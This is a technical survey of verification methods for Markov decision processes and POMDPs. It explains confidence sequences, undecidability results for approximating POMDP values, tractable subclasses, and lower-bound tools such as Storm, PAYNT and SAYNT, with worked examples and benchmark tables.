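An MDP usually has many unknown probabilities, and the bounds on the optimal value are guaranteed only if every interval contains the true probability. The standard solution is to divide δ among the intervals. With δ = 0.1 and 100 actions that each either succeed or fail, each action gets 0.001, which widens the interval in the example to [0.338, 0.462]. The program then computes a lower bound L with the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and an upper bound U with the most favourable ones. The interval [L, U] contains the optimal value with 90% confidence. If many engineers repeated the whole procedure with new samples, we would expect at least 90% of their intervals to contain it.

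*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more samples and recomputing an interval because it is too wide can invalidate the guarantee. A 90% interval has a 10% chance of being wrong when the sample size is fixed in advance. Someone who computes a new interval after every batch has many chances to get a wrong one, and may stop because a wrong one happens to be narrow.

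Someone who keeps computing ordinary confidence intervals forever will, with probability 1, eventually get one that excludes the true value. The width of such an interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of samples, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of the running average exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√t infinitely often.

Kueffner and colleagues find this mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods that repeatedly sample and solve an MDP. The mistake seems to matter little in practice. They could not find a case where the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably failed, because the inequality gives much wider intervals than necessary.

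A simple repair is to divide δ among the looks at the data as well, for instance with an error probability of δ/2 at the first look, δ/4 at the second and so on. These add up to at most δ, but later looks need more samples for the same width. With δ = 0.1, the tenth look needs about 3.3 times as many as a single look would. If the engineer looks after every 1,000 samples, the intervals never become narrower than about ±0.019. Using increasingly large batches solves this but leaves long gaps between looks.

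### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each sample, that *all* contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer can therefore check the intervals as often as they like and stop sampling at any time, for any reason, without losing this guarantee.

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against each candidate probability q. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and predicts each outcome from the earlier ones. After each outcome, the gambler's money is multiplied by

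(predicted probability of the outcome) / (its probability according to q).

If q is the true probability, this is a fair game, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler ever has 1/δ units or more is at most δ. The method therefore rejects q once the gambler has more than 1/δ units, and the candidates that remain form the interval.

Suppose q = 0.9 is a candidate for the probability of success, and the first two trials fail. The gambler predicts each trial from the observed frequencies, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The first prediction therefore gives success and failure probability 1/2 each, and the first failure multiplies the money by 0.5/0.1 = 5. The gambler then predicts another failure with probability 2/3, and the second failure brings the total to about 33 units. For δ = 0.1 the limit is 10 units, so the method rejects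 0.9 after two trials. After 400 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval is about [0.349, 0.452]. It is a third wider than the Hoeffding interval for a single look, but remains valid however often the data are checked.

Kueffner and colleagues also developed a version called ValueTest for actions with several possible successors. It tests whole probability distributions over the successors instead of finding a separate interval for each transition probability. It then finds the lowest and highest average value of the successors under the distributions it has not rejected. This avoids dividing δ among the successors and directly gives the bounds used in a Bellman update. Because the bounds are valid after every sample, the program can also use them to decide which actions to try next.

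The experiments measured how many samples each method needed to reach a chosen precision at 90% or 99% confidence. The scores below compare each method with the best one on each model and are averaged over all models.

| Method | Samples relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Best method with separate rounds of sampling and solving | 5.9 |
| Separate rounds, Hoeffding intervals, δ halved each round | 22 |
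| Corrected version of a published method from 2019 | 50 |

Kueffner and colleagues summarise this as a 50-fold reduction in samples over the previous state of the art. Since ValueTest scores 1.3, its reduction over the 2019 method is about 38-fold. Part of that comes from details other than the statistics. The third method in the table uses similar statistics to the 2019 method but starts with much smaller batches and chooses its samples differently, and it needs less than half as many samples. ValueTest needs about 4.5 times fewer samples than the best method that uses separate rounds. Some of the precision targets were very loose. The target was between 0.05 and 0.3 for most models, but it was 0.7 and 0.9 for two models of wireless networks, and an interval of width 0.9 excludes almost no possible values.

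The guarantee also requires some information about the model. Suppose a system repeats the same action until it succeeds. If success has any positive probability, the system eventually succeeds with probability 1, and otherwise it never does. Even after a million failures in a row, success could be either impossible or just very unlikely. The program therefore needs to be given the set of possible transitions, or at least a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. It must also observe the system's state after every step, so the method does not apply to POMDPs.

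## What can be approximated when the state is hidden

In a finite MDP, an algorithm can always make the lower and upper bounds converge once it has handled the end components. But Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every POMDP. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* as the claim that no algorithm can distinguish POMDPs whose value exceeds 2/3 from those whose value is below 1/3.

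The same proof works with 0.99 and 0.01, or with any pair of numbers closer to 1 and 0. An algorithm with a guaranteed error of at most 0.4 would return at least 0.59 for a POMDP of the first kind and at most 0.41 for one of the second, so it would tell the two kinds apart, which no algorithm can do. The same argument rules out a guarantee of any error below 1/2. A program that always answers 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

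The result concerns a single algorithm that must work on all POMDPs. Many individual POMDPs can still be approximated closely. For example, Storm's lower and upper bounds for the board game agree to five digits.

### A POMDP that checks a computation

The proof uses POMDPs in which the decision-maker observes nothing, so a deterministic policy is just a sequence of actions. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) explains that such a model is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter, moves between states at random, and accepts the word with some probability. The actions are the letters, and the decision-maker looks for the word most likely to be accepted.

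*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) retells an argument that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989. The argument starts from a program with a finite list of instructions and two whole-number counters. Such programs can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever halt. In the POMDP built from the program, the decision-maker has to dictate a complete record of a halting run. The record gives each counter's value after every step as a row of that many identical letters. The automaton can easily check that the record follows the instructions, except that its memory is finite, so it cannot count the letters in a long row and compare the number with the next row.

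It tosses coins instead. Suppose two successive rows with i and j letters should have the same length. The automaton runs a contest between two imaginary players, Different and Same. For Different, it tosses a red coin twice per letter of the first row and an orange coin twice per letter of the second. For Same, it tosses a blue coin and a green coin once per letter of both rows. A player wins if one of their coins shows nothing but heads and the opponent has no such coin. If i = j, all four coins get the same number of tosses and the contest is fair. If i = 10 and j = 22, the red coin gets 20 tosses, while Same's coins get 32 each, so Different is about 2,048 times as likely to win. (The automaton also counts both rows modulo 12, which exposes every difference that is not a multiple of 12.)

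The automaton runs a contest for every such pair of rows. Its verdict on the record is "correct" if Same wins every contest and "incorrect" if Different wins every contest. Usually neither happens, so the decision-maker dictates the record repeatedly. The automaton moves to the target at the first "correct" verdict unless ten "incorrect" verdicts come first. For a true record of a halting run, the two verdicts are equally likely, so ten "incorrect" verdicts come first with probability 1/1,024 and the value exceeds 0.99. If the program never halts, every record contains an error, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct", and the value is at most 0.01. Anyone who could approximate the value could therefore tell whether the program halts.

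Rote estimates that a run of m steps requires about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions of the record, or about 8 · 10⁶⁰ for ten steps.

Fijalkow gives a different proof, which shows how a POMDP can magnify a tiny advantage. In each round, the system goes left or right with probability 1/2. A series of trials follows. In each trial, the system stays where it is with probability x if it is on the left and 1 − x if it is on the right, and otherwise a new round starts. With x = 0.51, a system that stays for 100 trials is about 55 times as likely to be on the left as on the right. If only the left side leads to the target, the decision-maker can succeed with probability 0.98, given enough rounds, and more trials per round bring this as close to 1 as desired. With x at most 0.5, the decision-maker never does better than 1/2. Each trial can run another automaton on a word, so that x is the probability that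 the automaton accepts it. The value of the POMDP is then 1 if the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and at most 1/2 otherwise. No algorithm can decide which is the case, so none can approximate the value even coarsely, just as none can compare it exactly with a threshold.

Exact comparisons can be undecidable even for small models. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructs an automaton with 7 states and 5 letters for which no algorithm can decide, given the starting distribution, whether any word's acceptance probability exceeds the limit.

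### Why the upper bound is the side that fails

Every POMDP has computable lower bounds that converge to its reachability value V. Let Vₙ be the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps. A program can compute Vₙ exactly, because there are only finitely many n-step plans. For any ε > 0, some policy reaches the target with probability at least V − ε/2. Every successful run takes finitely many steps, so for some k this policy reaches the target within k steps with probability at least V − ε, and therefore V_k ≥ V − ε. Since Vₙ never falls as n grows and never exceeds V, it converges to V.

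Every sound method of computing upper bounds leaves a gap on some POMDP, however long it runs. If a program could also compute upper bounds Uₙ that converge to V for every POMDP, it could increase n until Uₙ − Vₙ ≤ ε and so approximate the value of any POMDP, which is impossible. The POMDP with the gap depends on the method, because a programmer who knows the value of one particular model can build it into the code.

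In the two-counter example, if the program halts, Vₙ may stay close to 0 for more than 10⁶⁰ steps and then climb above 0.99. If the program runs forever, Vₙ never exceeds 0.01, but no method can rule out a later rise in every such case.

If the value exceeds a limit, a search will eventually confirm it, but no method can always confirm that the value is below the limit. For an adversary who cannot see the state, this means that a long enough search will find every attack that breaks the limit, but we may be unable to prove that no such attack exists.

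The argument also implies that refining the grid cannot make the upper bounds of Norman and colleagues converge on every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited, so any claim that they converge needs further conditions. Fijalkow and colleagues say that the bounds PRISM and Storm compute for undiscounted reachability have no general guarantee of converging to the value.

The policy that succeeds within k steps needs only finite memory, so finite-state controllers, which have a fixed, finite memory, come arbitrarily close to the optimum. Restricting policies to these controllers therefore does not make the quantitative problem decidable, as *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) confirms.

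### Limits on time and on the number of beliefs

If the objective itself has a limit of n steps, Vₙ is the exact answer. Discounting has nearly the same effect as a limit. If every reward lies between 0 and R, all the rewards after the first n steps together add at most

γⁿ · R / (1 − γ),

so the best n-step value is a lower bound on the discounted optimum, and adding this amount gives an upper bound. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the gap is below 0.01 after 149 steps, whatever the model. The difficulty is the amount of computation. With two actions and two observations, there are about 5 · 10⁸⁹ different histories of 149 steps, so practical algorithms need better bounds than this one.

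Madani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given discounted total reward. The value can still be approximated, because approximation doesn't require settling cases where the value exactly equals that total.

The gap also closes if only finitely many beliefs can arise from the starting belief, because the belief MDP is then finite and interval iteration solves it. This happens when the moves and observations are deterministic and only the initial state is uncertain. Each history then either rules out an initial state or moves it to one definite state, so a model with n states has at most (n + 1)ⁿ beliefs, which is 625 for four states. It also happens when a system reports its state with a constant delay, since the last reported state and the actions taken since then determine the belief.

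### Why safety is easier than reachability

An algorithm can approximate the value of every POMDP with a safety objective, which asks for the highest probability of avoiding a set of failure states forever. This value equals 1 minus the *lowest* probability of reaching failure, while the proofs above are about the highest. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) points out that those proofs do not settle the case of the lowest probability. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) had already treated this case without observations.

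The reason is that any violation of safety happens after finitely many steps. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) deduces that any policy under which failure is possible fails with positive probability. *Revelations* (2024) bounds the number of steps. A set of hidden states is safe if a single policy is certain to avoid failure forever from every state in the set. If a set is not safe, every policy has a path of at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps from the set to failure, where n is the number of states.

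This is enough to construct two bounds that converge. Divide time into blocks of 2ⁿ steps and choose a small δ > 0. At the start of a block, there are two possibilities:

- The belief gives some safe set a probability of at least 1 − δ. The decision-maker can then switch to the policy that protects this set, and fails with probability at most δ.
- No safe set has that much probability. Then the states with a non-negligible probability do not form a safe set, so whatever the policy does, failure occurs within the block with probability at least c, where c > 0 depends only on δ and the model.

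The highest probability of surviving k blocks is an upper bound on the safety value. A policy that survives for k blocks as well as possible, but switches to a protective policy at the first opportunity, gives a lower bound. The gap is at most

δ + (1 − c)^k,

because (1 − c)^k limits the probability of surviving all k blocks without an opportunity to switch. Making δ small and then k large closes the gap.

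Suppose a machine is sound with probability 0.9 and cracked with probability 0.1. It has to keep running, and each run breaks a cracked machine with probability 1/2 but never breaks a sound one. The probability of surviving n runs, 0.9 + 0.1 · (1/2)ⁿ, is an upper bound on the probability that the machine never breaks. The set that contains only the sound state is safe, which gives a lower bound of 0.9. After ten runs, the interval is [0.9, 0.9001].

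The argument fails for reachability because a policy can delay success without lowering its chance of success, which is why no policy attains the optimal value of 1 in the waiting example. *Revelations* proves that for safety, an optimal value of 1 means that some policy is certain to stay safe. For reachability, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide whether the optimal value is 1.

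Discounting is another way to approximate safety. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that maximising a suitable discounted reward becomes equivalent to maximising safety as the discount factor γ tends to 1. If a failure of the machine at run t has weight γᵗ, its expected discounted failure is 0.0905 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0980 at γ = 0.99, while the true failure probability is 0.1.

### POMDPs in which a known state stays known

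Researchers have also looked for classes of POMDPs in which reachability itself can be approximated. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together leave only one possible next state. Transitions may still be random, but the number of states the decision-maker considers possible can never increase, so once the decision-maker knows the state, it stays known.

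A version of the Tiger problem, a standard benchmark, shows how the algorithm works. A tiger is behind the left or the right door, with probability 1/2 each. Listening correctly indicates the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Opening a door ends the game. Opening the tiger's door always loses and, in this version, opening the other door wins with probability 0.8. Opening a door at once wins with probability 0.4, and listening once beforehand raises this to 0.68. With more listening, the probability approaches 0.8, the optimal value.

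A simple program would unfold the belief MDP into a tree, with a branch for every action and every observation, then stop at some depth and count each undecided belief as 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. In the Tiger problem, this upper bound never falls below 1, because the player can always keep listening. The two rooms in the earlier example caused the same trouble, and merging them solved it. In Tiger, however, listening keeps producing new beliefs, so the program cannot simply merge them all.

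However, there are only finitely many *sets* of possible states, and Fijalkow and colleagues look for end components among these sets. One such end component is the set {left, right} with the action of listening. The algorithm then applies two rules.

The probability of each noise depends on where the tiger is, so a player who listens long enough can learn its position with any desired confidence, and listening carries no penalty. The algorithm therefore splits the belief into two branches, "left" and "right", each with probability 1/2, as if the player already knew the tiger's position. In most POMDPs this assumption gives only an upper bound, but here it gives the exact value.

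When the player knows that the tiger is on the left, further listening doesn't help, so the algorithm drops listening and keeps only the actions that leave the end component. The best of these is opening the right-hand door, which wins with probability 0.8. The same applies when the tiger is on the right, so the value is 0.8 and the bounds meet.

If both noises were equally likely wherever the tiger was, listening would give no information, and the algorithm would not split. In an end component of this kind, only finitely many beliefs can arise, so the algorithm can compare all the exits directly. This version of the Tiger problem would have just one belief, and the value would be 0.4.

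A third rule deals with states that become less and less likely but never impossible. Suppose the machine that may be cracked has to finish a job, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if the machine is sound and 0.2 if it is cracked. The operator can start the job, which ends the process either way, or first make a test run, which breaks a cracked machine with probability 1/2. Starting at once is best and succeeds with probability 0.74. But the operator could keep testing, and a sound machine would pass every test, so the simple upper bound stays at 0.9 or more. Splitting does not apply, because every test might break the machine and so lead out of the set {sound, cracked}, which is therefore not part of an end component.

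The algorithm cuts every state whose probability is below θ = ε/(2n), where n is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The machine model has four states (sound, cracked, finished and failed), so θ = 0.0125 for ε = 0.1.

| Tests passed | Probability of a crack | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | Continue the tree |
| 1 | 0.053 | Continue the tree |
| 2 | 0.027 | Continue the tree |
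| 3 | 0.014 | Continue the tree |
| 4 | 0.007 | Delete the cracked state |

After the cut, only the sound state remains, and testing can no longer change anything. The exit rule leaves the job as the only option, so the tree ends. The lower bound is 0.74. The algorithm gets the upper bound of 0.765 by adding θ for each of the two states that were possible at the start.

Both bounds are valid in general. Deleting probability can only lower the computed value, and each deleted state lowers it by at most θ. Since the set of possible states never grows, the total loss along a branch is at most nθ = ε/2. The bounds converge because every split or cut shrinks the set of possible states, so each branch contains at most n − 1 splits and cuts. No part of the tree can stay undecided forever without a split or cut, because its actions would then form an end component larger than the maximal one the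 exit rule had already handled. The undecided part therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor every 2^(n+1) + 1 levels.

That factor can be extremely close to 1. For the machine, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 at a depth of about 6 · 10⁸⁶ levels, although the tree is complete after 11 levels. In general, the guaranteed running time is triply exponential in the size of the model.

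### POMDPs that sometimes announce the state

The waiting example is not posterior-deterministic, because even a decision-maker who knows that the system is not ready cannot tell whether one more wait makes it ready. If a display is added that shows the true state after each step with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank, the decision-maker can wait until it shows "ready" and then act, which succeeds with probability 1. This policy attains the optimal value, which no policy could attain without the display.

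Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, study POMDPs in which every visit to a state has a positive probability of revealing that state. They prove that an optimal policy always exists and that an algorithm can approximate the value in exponential time. Both results hold for reachability and for the broader class of parity objectives, which concern what happens infinitely often.

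Announcements put a limit on how long the outcome can stay open. Let n be the number of states, m the number of actions and d the smallest positive probability of a next state together with its signal. Some optimal policy then has, in every block of n + 2 steps, a probability of at least

q = d² · (d/m)ⁿ

of reaching a state that settles the outcome and learning that it has done so. The probability of remaining undecided after k blocks is therefore at most (1 − q)^k. Once this is below ε, the best value within that many steps, plus ε, is an upper bound. The program also has to avoid listing every history, so it rounds each belief to a point on a fine grid. If T is the number of steps, an error of at most ε/(T + 1) per step keeps the total error from rounding within ε.

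As with the previous class, the guarantee is far too loose to be useful in practice. The waiting example has four states if success and failure are counted separately. With the display, the formula gives about 3 · 10¹⁶ steps for ε = 0.01, yet waiting seven times and then acting succeeds with probability 0.992. Asadi and colleagues leave the practical use of their algorithm to future work. For long-run averages, *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximation is EXPTIME-hard, so some models require exponential time.

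### How much of practice these classes cover

The impossibility result matters mainly in verification, since most applications of POMDPs in robotics, medicine and dialogue systems use discounted rewards or a limited number of steps.

Posterior-deterministic models fit problems in which the hidden fact never changes. Fijalkow and colleagues mention models from conservation biology and medicine in which the decision-maker sees the current state but does not know which of several sets of transition probabilities is correct. Posterior-deterministic models can include noisy sensors but not unseen random movement, which is common. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor sometimes moves the wrong way between cells that look the same, so its model falls outside the class. The original Tiger problem also falls outside it, because opening a door restarts the game with the tiger placed at random.

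The corridor robot would be a revealing POMDP if it occasionally received its exact position, wherever it was. This information must be free of error, so a sensor that is right 99.9% of the time is not enough. Many hidden conditions, such as an early illness, may never be detectable with certainty. Neither class contains the other. The Tiger problem is posterior-deterministic but not revealing, because listening never establishes for certain where the tiger is, while the waiting example with a display is revealing but not posterior-deterministic.

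The two classes cover useful special cases, but they leave out models in which a hidden state keeps changing while imperfect sensors track it, which are much of the appeal of POMDPs. For these models, software computes lower bounds from policies and upper bounds from easier problems, but there is no general guarantee that the bounds will meet.

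## Lower bounds for POMDPs: policies and partial exploration

The exact value of a POMDP policy is a lower bound on the optimal value only if the policy is observation-based, meaning that it depends only on past actions and observations. In the guessing game, a player who could see the state would earn 1, which is twice the optimal value.

A policy is easy to evaluate if it is a finite-state controller. Each pair of a hidden state and a controller memory node leads to the next pair with fixed probabilities, so the pairs form a finite Markov chain, which interval iteration or any other sound method can solve. A three-node controller for a POMDP with 1,000 states gives a chain of at most 3,000 pairs. Finding a policy whose value is close to the optimum is harder.

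### Blind policies and the point-based backup

A blind policy takes the same action forever and ignores all observations. If R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, the alpha-vector of the blind policy for a satisfies

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′), summing over all successors s′.

This requires solving one system of linear equations per action. In the version of the Tiger problem where opening the tiger-free door wins with probability 0.8 and there is no discounting, the blind policies have the vectors (0.8, 0) for opening the right door, (0, 0.8) for opening the left door and (0, 0) for listening forever. The first entry is the value when the tiger is on the left, and the second is the value when it is on the right. When both positions are equally likely, opening either door gives a lower bound of 0.4.

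A point-based backup adds one vector, chosen to be good at one particular belief b. For each action a and each possible observation o, it works out the next belief and picks the existing vector with the highest value there, written α_{a,o}. The new plan takes action a and then continues with the plan that fits the observation, so its vector is

α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o) · α_{a,o}(s′), summing over s′ and o.

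The backup keeps the vector α_a that is highest at b. In the Tiger problem, suppose b is the even belief and the action is listening. A noise on the left changes the belief to (0.85, 0.15), where opening the right door is best, and a noise on the right does the reverse. If the tiger is on the left, the player hears it there with probability 0.85 and then wins with probability 0.8, which gives 0.68. The other entry is the same by symmetry. Repeating the backup at other beliefs gives:

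| Belief used | New vector | Value at that belief |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.68, 0.68) | 0.68 |
| (0.85, 0.15) | (0.782, 0.578) | 0.751 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | (0.578, 0.782) | 0.751 |
| (0.5, 0.5) again | (0.751, 0.751) | 0.751 |

The last vector corresponds to the plan of listening until two noises agree, which takes at most three attempts. The decision-maker can follow this plan from any belief, so the vector is a lower bound at every belief, even though the backup was computed at only one.

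A full Bellman update has to consider every way of assigning a follow-up plan to each observation. With 100 vectors and 10 observations, that is 10²⁰ plans per action, whereas the point-based backup builds one. How well the point-based backup works depends on which beliefs it uses, and the heuristic search methods described later choose them with the help of an upper bound.

### Stopping at a belief

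Another approach builds part of the belief MDP and solves it like any other finite MDP. At some beliefs, called cut-offs, the program stops exploring and uses a known lower bound in place of the successors.

*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, by Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, illustrates this with the three-state waiting example. The belief, written with the probability of "not ready" first, starts at (1, 0) and becomes (1/2, 1/2) after one wait and (1/4, 3/4) after two. If the program stops exploring there and the decision-maker acts, the reward is 1 with probability 3/4, so the expected reward is 0.75. The Bellman update carries this value back to the start, because acting earlier would give an expected reward of only 0 or 0.5. This makes the lower bound 0.75, and exploring further brings it as close to 1 as desired.

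If rewards are never negative, 0 is a valid cut-off value, but here it would give a bound of only 0.5. Bork and colleagues instead fix an observation-based policy, compute its value from each hidden state, and average these values according to the belief. The values form an alpha-vector, so the program computes them once and then needs only one average per cut-off.

A better fixed policy gives a better bound without further exploration. Suppose the policy tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between waiting and acting. From the ready state it earns 1, because it eventually acts. From the unready state it earns x = ½ · (½x + ½), so x = 1/3. Its value at the cut-off (1/4, 3/4) is therefore 0.833, instead of 0.75. If the policy acts with probability only 0.01 at each step, its value there is 0.995.

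### Why clipping is needed, and what it charges

In the waiting example, the belief keeps changing by less and less, so exploration produces infinitely many nearly identical beliefs. Belief clipping moves such a belief to a nearby one on a finite grid. A grid with resolution η consists of the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/η.

Convexity makes the upper bound easy, because a straight line between the values at two beliefs never falls below the value function. In the earlier example, the hidden states are left and right, and the three plans are worth 1 − p, p and 0.6, where p is the probability of right. With η = 2, the grid beliefs are p = 0, 0.5 and 1. At p = 0.6, the line between the values at 0.5 and 1 has height 0.68, while the true value is 0.6, so the line is a correct upper bound but not a lower bound.

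Clipping therefore relies on a different argument. It removes some probability from the belief so that the rest is proportional to a grid belief. At p = 0.6, removing 0.2 from the right state leaves equal amounts on both sides:

(0.4, 0.6) = 0.8 · (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 · (0, 1).

The decision-maker can also use the best policy for the grid belief (0.5, 0.5) at this belief. With weight 0.8, the policy earns 0.6, as it would at the grid belief. The remaining weight of 0.2 is on a state where the policy may do badly, so clipping uses the least that any policy could earn from that state. Here that minimum is 0, so the lower bound is 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48.

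In general, let δ(s) be the probability removed from state s, Δ the total removed and b̃ the grid belief. Then

V(b) ≥ (1 − Δ) · V(b̃) + Σ δ(s) · L(s),

where L(s) is the minimum expected reward from s in the fully observable MDP. An ordinary MDP solver can compute L(s) in advance.

Bork and colleagues choose the grid belief by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each grid belief, exactly one of which must equal 1, and a variable for the probability removed from each state. It minimises Δ, the total probability removed. If the smallest possible Δ is 1, no grid belief is usable, because each one gives some probability to a state that has probability 0 under b.

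The smallest Δ does not always give the best bound. From (0.4, 0.6), moving to (0, 1) removes 0.4, twice as much as before. But the best policy at (0, 1) earns 1, so the bound is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6, the exact value. The integer program cannot account for this because it runs before the values at the grid beliefs are known.

Clipping is also of limited use for minimising costs. If some policy never reaches the goal from a state, the worst-case cost there is infinite, so any bound that includes it is useless.

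### How tight the bounds were

Bork and colleagues implemented both techniques in Storm and allowed each run two hours and 64 GB of memory. The table shows the results of using cut-offs alone on six maximisation problems. The upper bounds come from a separate grid-based algorithm.

| Model | States | Lower bound | Time | Upper bound | Lower bound is at most this far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
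| Refuel 06 (probability) | 208 | 0.67 | under 1 s | 0.69 | 3% |
| Refuel 08 (probability) | 470 | 0.45 | under 1 s | 0.51 | 12% |
| Drone 4-1 (probability) | 1,226 | 0.79 | under 1 s | 0.94 | 16% |
| Drone 4-2 (probability) | 1,226 | 0.86 | under 1 s | 0.97 | 11% |
| Netw-p 2-8-20 (reward) | about 20,000 | 537 | 2.3 s | 558 | 4% |
| Netw-p 3-8-20 (reward) | about 200,000 | 769 | 290 s | 819 | 6% |

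Only three of these six bounds were less than 10% off, whereas most bounds in the whole test set were. The worst results came from a network model with a cost to minimise, where a policy gives an upper bound. Cut-offs gave an upper bound of 6.56 on the minimum cost, while PRISM bounded it within [3.17, 3.2].

Clipping rarely improved the bound enough to justify the extra running time. On the largest model in the table, even the coarsest grid raised the running time from 290 to 6,640 seconds without improving the bound. The main exceptions were two models of a robot collecting rock samples at minimal cost. On the smaller one, cut-offs gave an upper bound of 38, and clipping with η = 4 lowered it to 20, which matched the lower bound from the other algorithm.

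### Searching for small controllers

PAYNT, a tool originally written to synthesise probabilistic programs, searches directly among finite-state controllers. There are far too many to evaluate one at a time. With four actions and six observations, a two-node controller has an entry for each of the 12 combinations of node and observation. Each entry specifies one of four actions and one of two next nodes, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, such controllers.

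Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, handle whole families of controllers at once. For each family, PAYNT solves an easier problem in which the decision-maker may choose a different entry from the family in every hidden state, even in states that look the same. This is an ordinary MDP, and its optimum is an upper bound on what any controller in the family can earn. There are three possible outcomes:

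- The upper bound is no better than the best controller found so far. PAYNT discards the whole family.
- The optimal policy makes the same choice in all states that look the same. It is then a controller in the family, and the best one.
- The policy makes different choices in states that look the same. PAYNT splits the family at one such conflict and examines the parts.

These upper bounds apply only to controllers in the family. Even if no three-node controller can achieve a value above 0.9, a four-node controller might. PAYNT therefore provides only lower bounds on a POMDP's maximal value, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out.

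PAYNT starts with controllers that have no memory and adds a node only where the conflicts seem to do the most harm. In one example, a robot in a slippery maze has to go right in one cell and left in another that looks the same. No memoryless controller is certain to reach the target, so PAYNT adds memory for this observation. A second pair of cells still rules out a suitable controller, so PAYNT adds memory there too. The third search finds a controller that reaches the target in 7.17 steps on average.

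On larger models, the default search also ignores choices that the easier problem did not favour, which saves time but may exclude the best controller. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the best results with those of Storm's belief exploration:

| Model | Storm | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4-0.1 (maximal probability) | 0.85 in 1,913 s | 0.92 in 874 s |
| Drone 4-2 (maximal probability) | 0.92 in 1,902 s | 0.97 in 611 s |
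| Hallway (minimal steps) | 19.2 in under 1 s | 14.9 in 156 s |
| Rocks 12 (minimal cost) | 20 in 230 s | 42 in 3 s |

The controller for the drone model needed only two additional memory nodes, and its value of 0.97 equals the known upper bound. PAYNT failed to find a good controller for the rocks model.

Even with a fixed memory size, finding the best deterministic controller is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every model. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic solver to make a policy's choices one by one. After each choice, a model checker computes the best value that is still possible. If that value misses the requirement, the solver rules out every policy with the same combination of choices. The solver can also enforce extra conditions, such as requiring the policy to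 fit into a small decision tree.

### Combining search and exploration

Belief exploration and controller search have difficulty with different models. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of each case. In the first, the best policy always takes the same action and reaches the target in 4 steps on average. PAYNT finds it in under a second, but Storm, which can explore only part of the infinite belief MDP, finds a policy that takes about 4.1 steps. In the second, only nine beliefs can arise, so Storm solves the problem easily, while PAYNT has to search a space of about 20 billion controllers.

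Their combined tool, SAYNT, alternates between the two. By default, it runs PAYNT for 60 seconds and Storm for 10, then repeats.

PAYNT's controller provides the cut-off values. At each cut-off belief, Storm computes the controller's value when started in each of its memory nodes and uses the highest. If the system reaches this belief during execution, the policy from the exploration switches to the controller, starting in the node with the highest value. The combined policy is again a finite-state controller, so its value is a lower bound.

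In the other direction, Storm's policy guides PAYNT's search. PAYNT first tries controllers that use only the actions Storm chose for each observation. If Storm's policy achieves a higher value than PAYNT's and uses several actions for the same observation, PAYNT also allows more memory for that observation.

On an artificial model called Lanes+, the aim is to minimise the expected number of steps. Storm alone found a policy that takes 18,870 steps and PAYNT one that takes 8,223. With PAYNT's controller at the cut-offs, Storm reached 6,471, and alternating between the two reached 4,805, the optimum. The best results within 15 minutes on this and four other models were:

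| Model | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT | Bound from the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ (minimal steps) | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 | 4,805 |
| Hallway (minimal steps) | 15.54 | 12.55 | 12.55 | 11.5 |
| Drone 8-2 (maximal probability) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Milos-97 (maximal reward) | 31.56 | 39.03 | 41.55 | 80 |
| Refuel 20 (maximal probability) | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

SAYNT's result for Refuel 20 is 60% better than Storm's, yet the optimal value could still be anywhere between 0.24 and 0.99.

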